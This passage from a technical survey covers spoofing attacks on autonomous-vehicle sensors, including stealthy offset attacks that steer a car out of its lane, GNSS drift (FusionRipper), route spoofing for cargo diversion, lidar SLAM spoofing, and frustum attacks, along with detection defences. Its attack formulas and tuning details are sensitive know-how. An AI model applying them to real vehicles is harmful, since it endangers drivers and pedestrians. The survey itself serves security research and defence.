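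The vehicle therefore needs very strong evidence before it can safely ignore an obstacle. Suppose a check flags 99% of spoofs and only 1% of real obstacles. With the original prior odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a real obstacle, a flagged obstacle is still about 10 times more likely to be real than spoofed. If the check flagged only 1 real obstacle in 10,000, the odds would be about 10 to 1 in favour of a spoof, which again leaves a 9% chance of a real pedestrian.

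When an attacker hides a pedestrian, the prior odds favour the attacker even more. If the chance that an apparently empty lane contains a hidden pedestrian is 1 in 10 million, driving on is the right decision given the readings, even though it occasionally causes a crash.

### Traces in the false readings

The premise that the readings match those of a real scene is true of a coherent spoof by definition, but many published attacks don't produce such readings. For example, the phantoms that researchers injected into an older lidar shifted by about 35 centimetres between frames. Modas and colleagues describe ultrasonic attacks that can give unstable readings and a radar attack that makes the false distance vary periodically. They also say a GPS attacker must first jam the receiver until it loses the real satellites, and a receiver could detect this interruption. If the network or another program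 can use such signs to reject a spoof, the argument's conclusion doesn't hold for that spoof.

Sensor noise makes this a matter of degree, because a small trace may be no larger than the normal variation between readings. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, give a limit on what any detector can achieve. Let P be the probability distribution of normal readings and Q the distribution of readings under attack. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For every detector,

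chance of missing an attack + chance of a false alarm ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

The inequality holds for any two distributions, so P can also stand for readings from real pedestrians and Q for readings from spoofed ones. If the distance between them is 0.1, the two error rates must add up to at least 90%. A detector that catches 15% of the spoofs, and so misses 85%, must therefore reject at least 5% of real pedestrians. A more powerful network can't improve on this limit if it receives the same readings. If the distance is 0, no detector can do better than guessing, and Khazraei and colleagues call such an attack strictly stealthy.

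The limit also shows how large a trace has to be. The better check in the earlier example caught 99% of spoofs and falsely flagged 1 real obstacle in 10,000. Its two error rates add up to about 1%, so the total variation distance between real and spoofed readings has to be at least about 0.99, which means they hardly overlap. A crude phantom might differ that much from a real obstacle, but a slight irregularity that also occurs in rain or on a rough road would not be enough.

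Attackers can also reduce their traces. Modas and colleagues describe an ultrasonic spoofer that adapts to the sensor's signals, removes the existing echoes and holds a false obstacle at a steady distance. Khazraei and colleagues, however, doubt that physical spoofing could produce the complete false images their attack requires, and assume that the attacker would have to alter the images in software. Imitating one distance reading seems easier than imitating the whole view of a street, so a coherent spoof is more realistic for simple sensors and small phantoms than for a false camera image that has to look right everywhere.

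A trace of spoofing is useful only if it reaches the network that makes the decision. If a lidar converts each returning pulse into a single distance, the network can't use an unusual pulse shape, even one that was obvious at the sensor. Giving the network more of the original signal may therefore defeat some spoofs that look coherent in the processed data.

### Obstacles that seem unlikely

Checking whether an obstacle suits its surroundings limits where a convincing spoof can appear, but doesn't defeat it. For example, a pedestrian in the middle of a motorway has a lower prior chance of being real. If that chance is 1 in 10 million, the same as the chance of a spoof, the vehicle should still brake, because there is a 50% chance that someone is there. An attacker can also place the fake pedestrian at a crossing, where a real one would be expected.

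A vehicle can reject an incoherent spoof, one whose context makes it physically impossible, such as a car floating above the road. But the vehicle has to correctly judge what is impossible, rather than just what its designers didn't expect.

A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why this matters, although it involved no spoofing. An Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, found that the vehicle first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, while travelling at about 44 miles an hour. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk and its design did not account for jaywalkers. Its classification alternated between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each change erased the record of her earlier movement, which the vehicle needed to predict her path.

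Uber's system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it was concerned about false alarms. A system that ignored obstacles because they seemed unlikely, or waited too long to confirm they were real, could make the same kind of mistake.

A more promising objection is that a vehicle can brake partially. A vehicle travelling at speed v needs a steady deceleration of v²/2d to stop within a distance d. At 50 kilometres an hour, that is about 1.6 metres per second squared for an obstacle 60 metres away, which is fairly gentle. For an obstacle 15 metres away it is 6.4, close to the limit of 7 on automatic braking in Uber's system.

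If a possible obstacle is far away, the vehicle can start slowing gently and collect more readings. This is reasonable in both streets because it leaves room to stop for a real pedestrian and does little harm if the pedestrian is a phantom. The vehicle can't respond perfectly in both streets, but it can reduce the harm a mistake causes. Gentle braking can't protect against a phantom that suddenly appears close to the vehicle, and a phantom that persists will still bring the vehicle to a stop.

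### Training on spoofed readings

Engineers could also train the network on spoofed readings, with the phantoms labeled as fake. This changes the network f but not its input x. If the spoofs are coherent, the same readings appear in the training data with two different labels, and the network can at best learn how often each label occurs. With 1,000 real pedestrians for every spoofed one, its confidence that a pedestrian is real should be 99.9%. With equal numbers, it should be 50%, which is far too low for ordinary streets, where nearly all pedestrians are real.

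Training on imperfect spoofs may help because the network can learn to recognize the traces they leave, but it can also have side effects. For example, adding false cars to the training data made two lidar detectors worse at finding real cars that were heavily occluded.

A network may also learn a trace specific to the equipment in its training data. To illustrate this kind of risk, a 2018 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues describes an experiment that added a pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, with the pixel's position revealing the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of the test images, which lacked the extra pixel. The network had learned to rely on the pixel even though the digits were still clear.

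A network trained on spoofs from one laboratory's laser might similarly learn a quirk of that laser and fail when an attacker uses another one. Jacobsen and colleagues reduced the problem with a training method that encourages the network to use more of the available information about the class. In a network that can run backwards, the method cut the error from 57.1% to 34.7%, which is far from a complete solution. Training on spoofed data can defeat attacks that share the traces in that data, but otherwise it mostly forces attackers to find equipment or settings that the network hasn't encountered.

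### More sensors

Extra sensors give the network more information about the street. With a camera and a lidar, the readings become x = (S_camera(w), S_lidar(w)). If an attacker adds a phantom pedestrian only to the lidar readings, the camera still shows the empty lane, so the combined readings may be incoherent. A robust network may therefore not believe a spoof of only one sensor, and Khazraei and colleagues say that a successful attacker may have to compromise other sensors as well.

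Checking one sensor against another works only if the second sensor would have detected a real pedestrian. In the Tempe crash, the lidar detected an object 5.2 seconds before impact, but the pedestrian became visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact. A vehicle that dismissed every lidar object the camera didn't confirm would have ignored her for about 3 seconds.

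The likelihood ratio measures how much weight to give a camera's failure to detect an obstacle. Suppose the camera never shows the lidar phantom, and in daylight it misses 1% of real pedestrians at the same distance. If the lidar reports a pedestrian and the camera doesn't, the odds that the pedestrian is real fall from the original 1,000:1 to 10:1. If the camera misses half of all pedestrians at night, the odds fall only to 500:1. Even a reliable second sensor may therefore not justify ignoring the obstacle, although it could justify slowing down and checking again.

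If the attacker controls both sensors and makes them show the same false pedestrian, the original argument still applies, with x standing for the combined readings. It also applies if radar is added, though the attacker then has to fake a third signal.

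## False positions maintained over time

A vehicle can compare each reading with the ones before it, so a single false reading is often easy to reject. If one reading places a car in the centre of its lane and the next, a tenth of a second later, places it 1.75 metres to the left, the software can discard the second because no car moves sideways that fast. An attacker who falsifies a series of readings can spread the same 1.75 metres over several seconds, so that no single step looks impossible.

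Moving the reported position in small steps can still be detected, because the software also has a record of its steering commands and a model of how the car responds to them. If the car steers right and its reported position moves left, something is wrong, however small the movement. A convincing series of false positions therefore has to follow the car's dynamics, the rules that determine how its position, heading and speed change.

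### Steering a fake state

Khazraei and colleagues worked out how to construct such a history. They use x for the vehicle's true state, such as its position and heading, instead of for its readings. The camera produces an image G(x), and the other sensors produce Cx plus noise, where C picks out the quantities they measure. The attacker chooses an offset s and replaces the readings, so that the controller receives

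G(x − s) and C(x − s) + noise.

If an attacker subtracts an offset s from a vehicle's true state x, the sensor readings show a fake state e = x − s. The controller steers to bring e to zero, which represents driving straight along the centre of the lane. When e is near zero, x is near s, so the real vehicle follows the offset. As s grows, the controller steers the vehicle out of its lane while the readings show it in the centre.

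The fake state also has to respond to steering as a real vehicle would. Let F(x) be the state that the vehicle would reach in the next time step without steering, and Bu the effect of the steering command u. The real vehicle moves according to

xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ) + Buₜ + disturbances.

The attacker updates the offset with

sₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ) − F(xₜ − sₜ).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives eₜ₊₁ = F(eₜ) + Buₜ + disturbances, so the fake state follows the same rule as the real one.

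In general, the attacker needs a running estimate of x to do this. If F is linear, the update simplifies to sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ), and the attacker only has to pick a small starting offset and let it evolve as an unsteered vehicle's state would.

### A limit on every detector

A longer history gives a detector more data, so traces that are too faint to notice in one frame can add up. Khazraei and colleagues call an attack ε-stealthy if, for every possible detector and at every moment after the attack begins,

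detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ ε.

A detector that raises alarms at random has equal true and false alarm rates, so ε is the most any detector can gain over guessing. In the strictly stealthy attack described earlier, ε is 0.

An older definition of stealthiness let evidence of an attack build up slowly, so a detector that ran long enough could eventually succeed. The newer definition limits the total evidence, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of attacked and normal readings. This divergence is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. An attack is ε-stealthy if the KL divergence over its whole history is no more than ln(1/(1 − ε²)), or about 0.01 for ε = 0.1.

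The total can stay this small because the controller itself removes the trace. The fake state begins with a small jump of size ‖s₀‖, and the controller corrects it like any other disturbance. In the simplest case, the remaining difference from normal driving shrinks by a constant factor q at each step, and the accumulated evidence is proportional to

‖s₀‖²(1 + q² + q⁴ + …) = ‖s₀‖²/(1 − q²).

This sum has a fixed limit however long the attack lasts. Halving the starting offset reduces it to a quarter.

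The main theorem gives conditions under which an attacker can push the vehicle at least a chosen distance α from its intended state and remain ε-stealthy for some ε. The attacker's estimate of the state has to be accurate enough, and the offset has to be able to grow without limit when nothing steers it. The controlled vehicle also has to recover quickly from disturbances:

L₁ + L₃‖B‖ < c₃/c₄.

Here L₁ and L₃ measure how far the vehicle and its controller depart from linear behaviour, and c₃/c₄ is larger when the vehicle recovers faster.

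The theorem also gives a probability of success. Let bₓ be the vehicle's normal range of variation and b the largest lasting difference between the fake state and normal driving. The attack's probability of success is the probability that, without an attack, the vehicle and its sensor noise would have stayed within their normal ranges for as long as the offset needs to reach α + b + bₓ. The extra b + bₓ is a margin, since normal variation could cancel part of the offset.

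The theorem doesn't guarantee a small ε, but if the attacker knows the state exactly, a sufficiently small starting offset can bring ε arbitrarily close to zero. A good controller makes the conditions easier to meet because it erases the initial jump faster. Large perception errors can make stealth harder to guarantee, but they also make the vehicle drive worse when nobody is attacking.

### A car that drifts out of its lane

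Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres a second in the centre of its lane, and an attacker shifts its reported heading 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, to the right. The controller steers left until the reported heading is straight. The car then actually points 0.01 radians to the left and drifts sideways at 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 metres a second.

Each second, the car drifts 0.25 metres to the left and the attacker moves its reported position another 0.25 metres to the right of the true one, so the car always appears to be centred. After about 3 seconds it has drifted 0.74 metres, enough to touch the lane line on a highway according to a figure cited in *SLAMSpoof*. After 7 seconds it has drifted 1.75 metres.

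The attacker has to falsify the heading reading as well as the camera image. Otherwise, the heading sensor would show the car pointing left while the camera showed it staying in the centre, and the controller could correct the heading or a detector could flag the conflict.

The drift in this example is linear, because a constant heading error adds the same distance every second. In an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright, an offset grows exponentially, because gravity pulls the rod down harder the farther it leans. With the values Khazraei and colleagues used for their pendulum, a small offset doubles about every 0.2 seconds.

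### Simulated attacks on a pendulum and a car

In the pendulum simulation, a neural network kept the rod upright using camera images and a measurement of the rod's angular velocity. The attack started with offsets of 0.001 in the angle and angular velocity and drove the rod into an unsafe position. A standard detector's output stayed at its normal level when the attacker used only the pendulum's dynamics or had an estimate of its state with small errors. Larger errors in the estimate made the attack easier to detect.

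In the other simulation, a network steered a car at 25 metres a second using images of the lane lines and a heading sensor. The initial offset was 1 millimetre in position and 0.001 radians in heading, a tenth of the heading error in the lane example. The car should therefore drift about 2.5 centimetres a second, or 75 centimetres in 30 seconds. The car moved left, and reversing the sign of the offset made it move right. In 1,000 runs, two detectors set to a 5% false alarm rate both raised alarms about as often during the attack as before it.

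The simulations are better evidence that the attack works than that the theorem's conditions hold. Khazraei and colleagues say that both systems meet the conditions, but their printed values for the pendulum exceed the limit of 0.057, since L₁ alone is at least 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.066. For the car, they report 0.0106 against a limit of 0.032, but the two values they multiply give about 0.030, just under the limit. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that doesn't meet them can still be vulnerable to the attack.

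The attacker in this model also has full knowledge of the vehicle's dynamics and controls every sensor that could reveal the offset. Falsifying the images would require digital access, for example through altered camera firmware, so that part of the attack isn't sensor spoofing. The researchers' detectors received only the position estimated from each image, so a program that examined the pixels might find signs of editing.

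### Gradual drift in a fused GNSS position

Falsifying a vehicle's satellite (GNSS) position is more practical, because an attacker can do it by radio. But most self-driving systems combine GNSS with lidar and inertial sensors, which should limit the damage. Shen, Won and colleagues tested whether it does in *Drift with Devil* (2020), using Apollo's localization software, which normally has an error of about 5 centimetres.

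The software uses a Kalman filter, a program that predicts the car's position from its motion and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In one dimension, the correction is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P/(P + R).

P is the filter's uncertainty about its prediction, and R is the uncertainty of the measurement. The filter treats a measurement as an outlier if

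(measurement − prediction)²/(P + R) > 3.841,

which means that it is more than about two standard deviations away. A sudden large jump therefore fails the test, while a small false step passes but has little effect. Lidar then corrects the estimate five times before the next GNSS measurement arrives.

Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging GNSS errors in many 10-second windows of driving. In artificial data without sensor noise, they could never shift the estimated position by more than 7.6 centimetres. In a recorded drive, 76% of the windows didn't allow the 0.895-metre shift needed to put a car off a local road, but 14% allowed more than 2 metres. The attack was possible in real driving because P, the filter's measure of uncertainty in the estimated position, sometimes rose. When P rises, the filter accepts larger errors and gives them more weight.

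In the vulnerable windows, the error grew exponentially. The false GNSS measurements pulled the estimate so far that the filter began to treat the correct lidar measurements as outliers and stopped using them. The researchers call this a take-over effect. The filter causes this growth, unlike the growth in the pendulum, which comes from the physics of the moving object.

FusionRipper, a GPS spoofing attack, first looks for a vulnerable period and then increases the false position offset exponentially. In the attack scenario, the attacker follows the victim's car in another car and tracks its position. If the victim's position estimate drifts right, the controller steers the car left to correct an error that doesn't exist.

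| Goal of the attack | Required drift, local road | Required drift, highway | Success with the best settings | Success with settings found beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the road | 0.895 m | 1.945 m | At least 97% | 84.2% |
| Enter the opposite lane | 2.405 m | 2.855 m | At least 91.3% | 80.7% |

The attacks could last up to two minutes, and with the best settings they succeeded in less than 35 seconds on average. The last column is more realistic, because an attacker can't normally try every setting on the same drive. Finding suitable settings beforehand took up to half a day.

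These results come from altering the GNSS data in six recorded drives, not from transmitting signals to a moving car. When Shen and colleagues accounted for inaccurate spoofing or the car's steering response, the success rates changed by less than 4%. They also assumed a design in which cameras and other perception sensors detect obstacles, but only localization determines whether the car has left its lane. A car that also tracks lane markings might detect the drift.

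### False routes that fit real roads

A false position history can also cover an entire journey. *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems* (Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir, 2018) considers a driver who wants to divert valuable cargo while a tracking device reports the assigned trip. The device checks GPS against inertial sensors, so it would detect a reported left turn when the vehicle had turned right.

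The driver can avoid this by following one route while the false GPS signals describe another with the same pattern of movement. A program called ESCAPE searches a road map for pairs of routes whose turns, bends and distances match closely enough for the difference to pass as sensor error. It allowed differences of up to 5.5 degrees for a turn and 2.8 degrees for a bend. The tracker might also contain a magnetometer, which works as a compass, so the researchers built a pair of small coils that gave one phone's compass a false direction.

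"Security of GPS/INS Based On-road Location Tracking Systems" reports simulations of a driver who spoofs GPS to appear to follow an assigned route while driving a different one with matching turns and curves. The simulations covered 1,000 trips in each of ten cities. In every city, at least 10% of the routes let the driver reach a point as far as 30 kilometres from the assigned destination. Regular street grids helped the driver most. In Manhattan and Chicago, the driver could reach more than 60% of the surrounding land on some trips, while London, Frankfurt and Atlanta offered fewer matching routes.

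The figures depend heavily on poor distance measurements. Narain and colleagues used data from phone accelerometers, which were so inaccurate that ESCAPE could match a stretch of road with one between 0.2 and 3.3 times as long. A self-driving car can measure distance much more accurately by counting wheel rotations. When they assumed more accurate sensors, far fewer trips in Chicago and San Francisco allowed a deviation of more than 5 kilometres. The attacker also had physical access to the vehicle, which a stranger in another car would not have.

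Checking the vehicle's general behaviour against GNSS doesn't solve this problem. Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues trained a model to recognise turns and stops from camera images and motion sensors, then compared its output with the movement implied by GNSS (*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, 2026). They tested this method on drives recorded in Alabama, after editing the coordinates. It detected every false turn and every case where GNSS showed a stationary car moving, as well as 88% to 93% of cases where the reported position froze while the car moved.

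These attacks all change what the car appears to be doing. Aldeen and colleagues exclude slow localization drift from their scope, along with attacks that preserve the same general behaviour. A false route with the same turns as the real one would fall into the second group.

### Interference outside experiments

Shen and colleagues cite a year-long investigation that identified 9,883 GNSS spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia since 2016. The figures are several years old and concern ships, so they don't indicate how often cars or drones now encounter false signals. They also don't include how many of the events involved a gradual, targeted drift.

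For road vehicles, Narain and colleagues cite a news report about a man who admitted buying an illegal GPS jammer to defeat the tracker in his company vehicle. A jammer doesn't create a false position, and he meant to deceive his employer, not to misdirect a car. Researchers have spoofed GPS on drones, a yacht and Tesla cars, but only in demonstrations.

### Moving a car on its lidar map

Lidar can locate a vehicle without satellites. In scan matching, a program shifts and rotates the latest point cloud until it fits a map or earlier scans, and the best fit gives the vehicle's position. Some programs build the map as they go, which is called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). Small changes to the points usually have little effect because the rest of the scene still fits.

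*SLAMSpoof* describes a way to find the places where this protection is weakest. On a long street with flat walls, the walls fix the vehicle's position from side to side, but only a few corners or posts may fix how far along the street it is. Let Jᵢ describe how the mismatch at point i changes when the estimated position moves. The sum H = Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ then shows how firmly the whole scan fixes the position in each direction. The researchers find the weakest direction v and score each point by

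Iᵢ = |v · uᵢ|,

where uᵢ is the direction in which that point helps most. A place is vulnerable if many high-scoring points lie within the roughly 80-degree view that one spoofer can affect.

The attacker can also use the scores to choose where to put the spoofer. In simulation, the chosen positions caused average errors of 14.1 metres when the attacker hid points and 11.0 metres when the attacker added a false wall. Random positions caused errors of 1.1 and 0.7 metres.

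The researchers then attacked a small ground vehicle outdoors, from up to 50 metres away, and tested three localization programs. Hiding points caused typical errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres, depending on the program, and a false wall caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. On a highway, an error of just 0.74 metres is enough to take a car to the lane line.

The test favoured the attacker, however, because the vehicle located itself by lidar alone, without GNSS or inertial sensors. The researchers also limited the lidar's range to 50 metres, which left the programs with fewer landmarks. The errors are in the estimated position, so the vehicle didn't necessarily move that far off course.

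Nagata and colleagues designed D-SLAMSpoof for places with many landmarks, such as city streets and building interiors, where the older attack often fails. The new attack replaces the curved false wall with a flat or corner-shaped one, whose points all pull the estimated position in similar directions. It also moves the wall steadily away from the vehicle, then brings it back and repeats.

The wall's speed matters because scan matching ignores pairs of points that are too far apart. If the limit is 1 metre and the lidar takes ten frames a second, a wall moving at 9.8 metres a second shifts 0.98 metres between frames, just within the limit. This speed caused the largest errors in simulation. When the researchers reduced the limit to 0.5 metres, the most damaging speed fell to 4.9 metres a second. As with FusionRipper, the most effective changes are just small enough for the software to accept.

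In simulations with 100 spoofer positions on each of three routes, D-SLAMSpoof caused an error of at least 3 metres in an average of 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary curved wall. In a physical test indoors, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time against three localization programs, at least two of which also used inertial data. But Nagata and colleagues obtained that rate by running the programs 100 times on each recording with different random settings, not by carrying out 100 separate laser attacks. They also used the VLP-16, a lidar with a predictable scan, and expect the attack to be less effective against lidars with random timing or pulse fingerprints.

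### Checking lidar against inertial sensors

The same researchers propose a defence called ISD-SLAM, which compares the movement estimated from lidar with the movement measured by inertial sensors or wheel rotation. A false wall doesn't affect those sensors. ISD-SLAM calculates

D = w₁ × direction error + w₂ × speed error,

where w₁ and w₂ are weights chosen in advance. If D exceeds a threshold, the vehicle stops using the lidar position and relies on dead reckoning, which estimates position by adding up measured movements. When the attack ends, ISD-SLAM restarts the lidar program and joins the new path to the old one.

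In simulation, 96% of the method's alarms were correct, and it detected 97% of the attacks' effects on localization. It also prevented the sharp growth in position error that occurred without it. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are hard to choose when the vehicle's route isn't known in advance.

Dead reckoning can replace lidar only for a limited time, because its errors accumulate. In an example from Narain and colleagues, a small constant error in a navigation-grade accelerometer produces a position error of 1.59 kilometres after an hour. The position error grows with the square of time, so it would be about 0.44 metres after one minute. Cheaper sensors drift faster, although wheel measurements can reduce the drift.

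ISD-SLAM may also miss a slow drift. It compares the directions of the two estimated movements using a normalised inner product, which is the cosine of the angle between them. For the 0.01 radians in the lane example, the cosine is 0.99995, where 1 means perfect agreement. The speeds would also be nearly equal. D-SLAMSpoof causes much larger errors and doesn't guide the vehicle along a chosen path, so it is uncertain whether a lidar spoofer could produce such a precise drift. The published tests of ISD-SLAM don't include an attacker who tries to stay below its threshold.

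## Cross-checking sensors, physics and time

ISD-SLAM compares a lidar position with inertial measurements, and three kinds of consistency check can similarly test whether the objects in a vehicle's sensor data are plausible. A physical check looks for effects that a real object would have, such as the empty area behind it in a lidar scan. A temporal check compares the latest readings with earlier ones, and a cross-sensor check compares one sensor's readings with another's. No check can reject a spoof that is coherent across all the data being compared, so a check's value depends on how much harder it makes the attack.

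### Shadows behind lidar objects

A lidar beam that hits a car can't reach the road behind it, so a real object leaves a shadow, an area of the point cloud with no points. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) manually checked for shadows in 120 scenes from KITTI, a collection of drives recorded in Karlsruhe. They found one behind 597 of 607 objects. The exceptions were objects such as a person standing directly in front of a car.

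A phantom object leaves a less complete lidar shadow than a real one. The lidar normally keeps only the strongest echo from each beam, so a false point replaces the true point farther along that beam. A phantom made of 200 points therefore removes at most 200 points from the road behind it. Close to the lidar, the road returns many more points than that, so the rest remain visible in the area that a real object would leave empty.

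Shadow-Catcher starts with the box that a detector has drawn around an object. It draws lines from the lidar through the corners of the box, and the two outermost lines mark the sides of the expected shadow. The length of the shadow is

l = d × h/(H − h),

where d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is the object's height and H is the height of the lidar. For a car 1.5 metres high whose far side is 8 metres from a lidar mounted at 2 metres, the shadow should be 8 × 1.5/0.5 = 24 metres long.

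The program then scores the points inside this area, giving less weight to likely measurement errors. If the score is too high for a real shadow, a classifier uses the density of the points to decide whether the object is a phantom, or whether it is real and an attacker has added points to its shadow. Without this second step, an attacker could use the check to make a vehicle ignore a real pedestrian.

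In tests on KITTI with up to 200 false points, Shadow-Catcher identified abnormal shadows with more than 94% accuracy and the right explanation for them with 96% accuracy. It took 3 to 21 milliseconds per object. Hau and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which an attacker with full knowledge of the check placed points in real shadows, and they report that Shadow-Catcher withstood it.

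They put its effective range at 10 metres. Farther away, the road returns so few points that an attacker with 200 false points can produce a realistic shadow. At 15 to 20 metres, a patch of road 2 metres square returned an average of 196 points. Hau and colleagues accept that no defence would work against an attacker who could match the lidar's point density. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues have since injected more than 6,000 points into an older lidar, so the 200-point limit is out of date for at least that model.

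The published accuracy may also be too optimistic. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, rebuilt Shadow-Catcher and got much worse results. They say the original study tuned its settings on the test data and used the correct bounding boxes from KITTI's labels, which a vehicle on the road wouldn't have. With boxes from four detectors that combine camera and lidar data, the rebuilt version rejected 64% to 97% of real objects, which would make it unusable in a vehicle. Hallyburton and colleagues had no access to the original code, so their version may account for some of the difference.

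Shadow-Catcher addresses spoofing but not adversarial objects. A real object whose shape confuses the detector still blocks the lidar's beams, so its shadow looks normal. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) reverses the procedure, starting from the shadows and looking for the objects that cause them. A shadow with no detected object in front of it suggests that the detector has missed something. This could help against both threats, but probably not if a spoofer removes every point across a wide part of the view, because no shadow outline would remain.

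### Objects with no past

Real objects rarely appear from nowhere. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) introduced a check called 3D-TC2, which predicts how objects should move and compares the predictions with the detector's boxes. Like Shadow-Catcher, it depends on those boxes being accurate. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, avoid this problem by working directly with lidar points. Their check has four steps:

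1. Estimate how each point moved between earlier frames. A small neural network, fitted again for each pair of frames, looks for movements that bring the points of one frame close to those of the next while keeping the points of each object together.
2. Use these movements to shift the points from earlier frames to where they should be now. Together they form a dense picture of the expected scene.
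3. Merge the expected points with the new frame and group nearby points into clusters.
4. Discard every cluster that contains an expected point. Any cluster left over has no past, so the program raises an alarm.

If the first step didn't keep each object's points together, the program could match real points from an earlier frame to a phantom's false points in a later one, and so fail to detect the phantom.

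Cho and colleagues tested ADoPT on nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded with a 32-beam lidar. They added dense phantom cars, cyclists and pedestrians of up to 200 points each, and sparse phantom cars of up to 64 points. ADoPT detected more than 85% of the attacks and raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of clean frames.

The older checks did worse overall. 3D-TC2 detected more than 98% of the dense false cars but only 48% to 57% of the false pedestrians, depending on the detector that supplied the boxes, and it raised false alarms on about 20% of clean frames. CARLO, which measures the empty space inside a box, raised an alarm on 48% of the frames with dense false cars and 47% of the clean ones, so its alarms were almost meaningless in this test. Cho and colleagues blame boxes that fit objects loosely or are wrong.

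Even ADoPT's false alarm rate is high for a moving vehicle. If the rate were 5%, a lidar that takes ten frames a second would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average. Some of these alarms could come when an error is most dangerous, because a child who runs out from behind a parked van is absent from earlier frames, just as a spoofed object would be.

A phantom has no past only when it first appears. If it stays in place for several frames, it becomes part of the expected scene. Cho and colleagues say that ADoPT covers only attacks on a single frame. An attacker might start a phantom far away, where a new object is less surprising, and move it towards the vehicle at a believable speed. ADoPT doesn't address adversarial objects, since a sticker or an oddly shaped object stays in the street and its points move as expected.

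### Labels that don't fit the object

When an adversarial pattern makes a camera system mistake a car for a pedestrian, the object is real and only its label is wrong. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, check the label against the object's physical properties and behaviour. Their program converts each camera detection into a three-dimensional box and tracks it to estimate the object's speed and acceleration. It then uses three types of evidence:

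- the object's size and surface texture
- how it moves, since cars and pedestrians turn and accelerate differently
- how it interacts with others, since a driver behind a mislabelled car will still match its speed and keep a safe distance

A statistical model called a conditional random field labels all the objects in the scene together, using the combination of labels that best fits this evidence. If its label for an object differs from the detector's, PhySense raises an alarm and suggests a correction.

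Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on about 54,000 short image sequences from nuScenes, KITTI and a driving simulator, after digitally adding adversarial patterns to vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. PhySense detected more than 99% of the wrong labels and falsely flagged up to about 5% of correctly labelled objects. It took an average of 37 milliseconds. Many of its mistakes involved confusing cars with trucks, which matters little because a vehicle would treat the two similarly. PhySense was only slightly less accurate on recordings from a Tesla Model 3 that followed vehicles with printed, displayed or projected patterns.

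The adaptive tests of PhySense were more demanding than those of CARLO. Yu and colleagues recomputed the adversarial patterns to mislead the detector and PhySense together. At least once, 12% of the patterns got past PhySense when the researchers targeted its analysis of texture and movement, and 7% did when they used only its final output as feedback. A third strategy, exploiting PhySense's reuse of labels from earlier frames, never worked. The researchers had to search by trial and error because parts of PhySense have no gradient to follow, and they acknowledge that an attacker with more time and computing power could do better.

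PhySense mainly defends against adversarial objects. It would accept a spoofed pedestrian with the right size and movement, because the label "pedestrian" would fit all the evidence, and Yu and colleagues say that false sensor readings could mislead it. They tested only attacks that change an object's label. If a pattern hides an object altogether, PhySense has no label to check.

### Comparing the camera with the lidar

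A cross-sensor check can catch some attacks of both types. Hallyburton and colleagues describe one called LIFE, which compares a lidar with a pair of cameras in three ways. It projects the objects detected by lidar onto the image and checks whether they match the objects detected by camera. It also calculates the positions of distinctive points in the images and looks for lidar points there. Finally, it uses learned models to predict each sensor's data and compares the predictions with the actual data.

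A lidar phantom in an empty lane should fail a cross-check with the cameras, because they show only road. A sticker that hides a car from the camera detector should also fail, because the lidar still detects the car. But an attacker can design an object to mislead both sensors. Hallyburton and colleagues cite an attack that optimised an object's shape and texture against a camera model and a lidar model together. The attack required detailed knowledge of both models.

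Sensor fusion can reject phantoms without a separate check, depending on how it combines the data. Some systems first find an object in the image and then look for lidar points in that direction, so they largely ignore a lidar phantom with no matching object in the image. Others combine the features their networks compute from each sensor, or detect objects separately in each sensor's data and merge the results during tracking.

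Hallyburton and colleagues tested simple lidar spoofing against four fusion models. They added 10 to 200 points copied from partly hidden cars, without trying to match the camera image. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the models. The fourth, EPNET, was vulnerable, probably because it accepted false detections too readily. Nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

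### False points in line with a real car

Hallyburton and colleagues then tried placing the false points in line with a real car. A single camera shows a car's direction much better than its distance. A box in the image that fits a car 25 metres away would also fit a larger vehicle farther away or a smaller one closer. Extended into the street, the box becomes a widening pyramid, or frustum, that contains every position the image allows. In a frustum attack, the spoofer places false lidar points inside this pyramid, in front of or behind the real car. The camera then seems to confirm the car's presence, and the lidar data gives it a false distance.

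In one example, a car 25 metres away returned 238 points, and the researchers added 20 false points about 7 metres behind it. A fusion model reported the car at the false position and missed the real one. The attacker needed to know roughly where the real car was but nothing about the model. A random scatter of points worked about as well as points copied from a car.

The researchers simulated more than 75 million of these attacks on KITTI scenes, against seven detectors. For each real car, they varied the number of points from 2 to 200 and their position from 10 metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it. When the car was 15 to 40 metres away, at least one combination produced a false detection in nearly 100% of cases. An attacker who could try only one combination would succeed less often.

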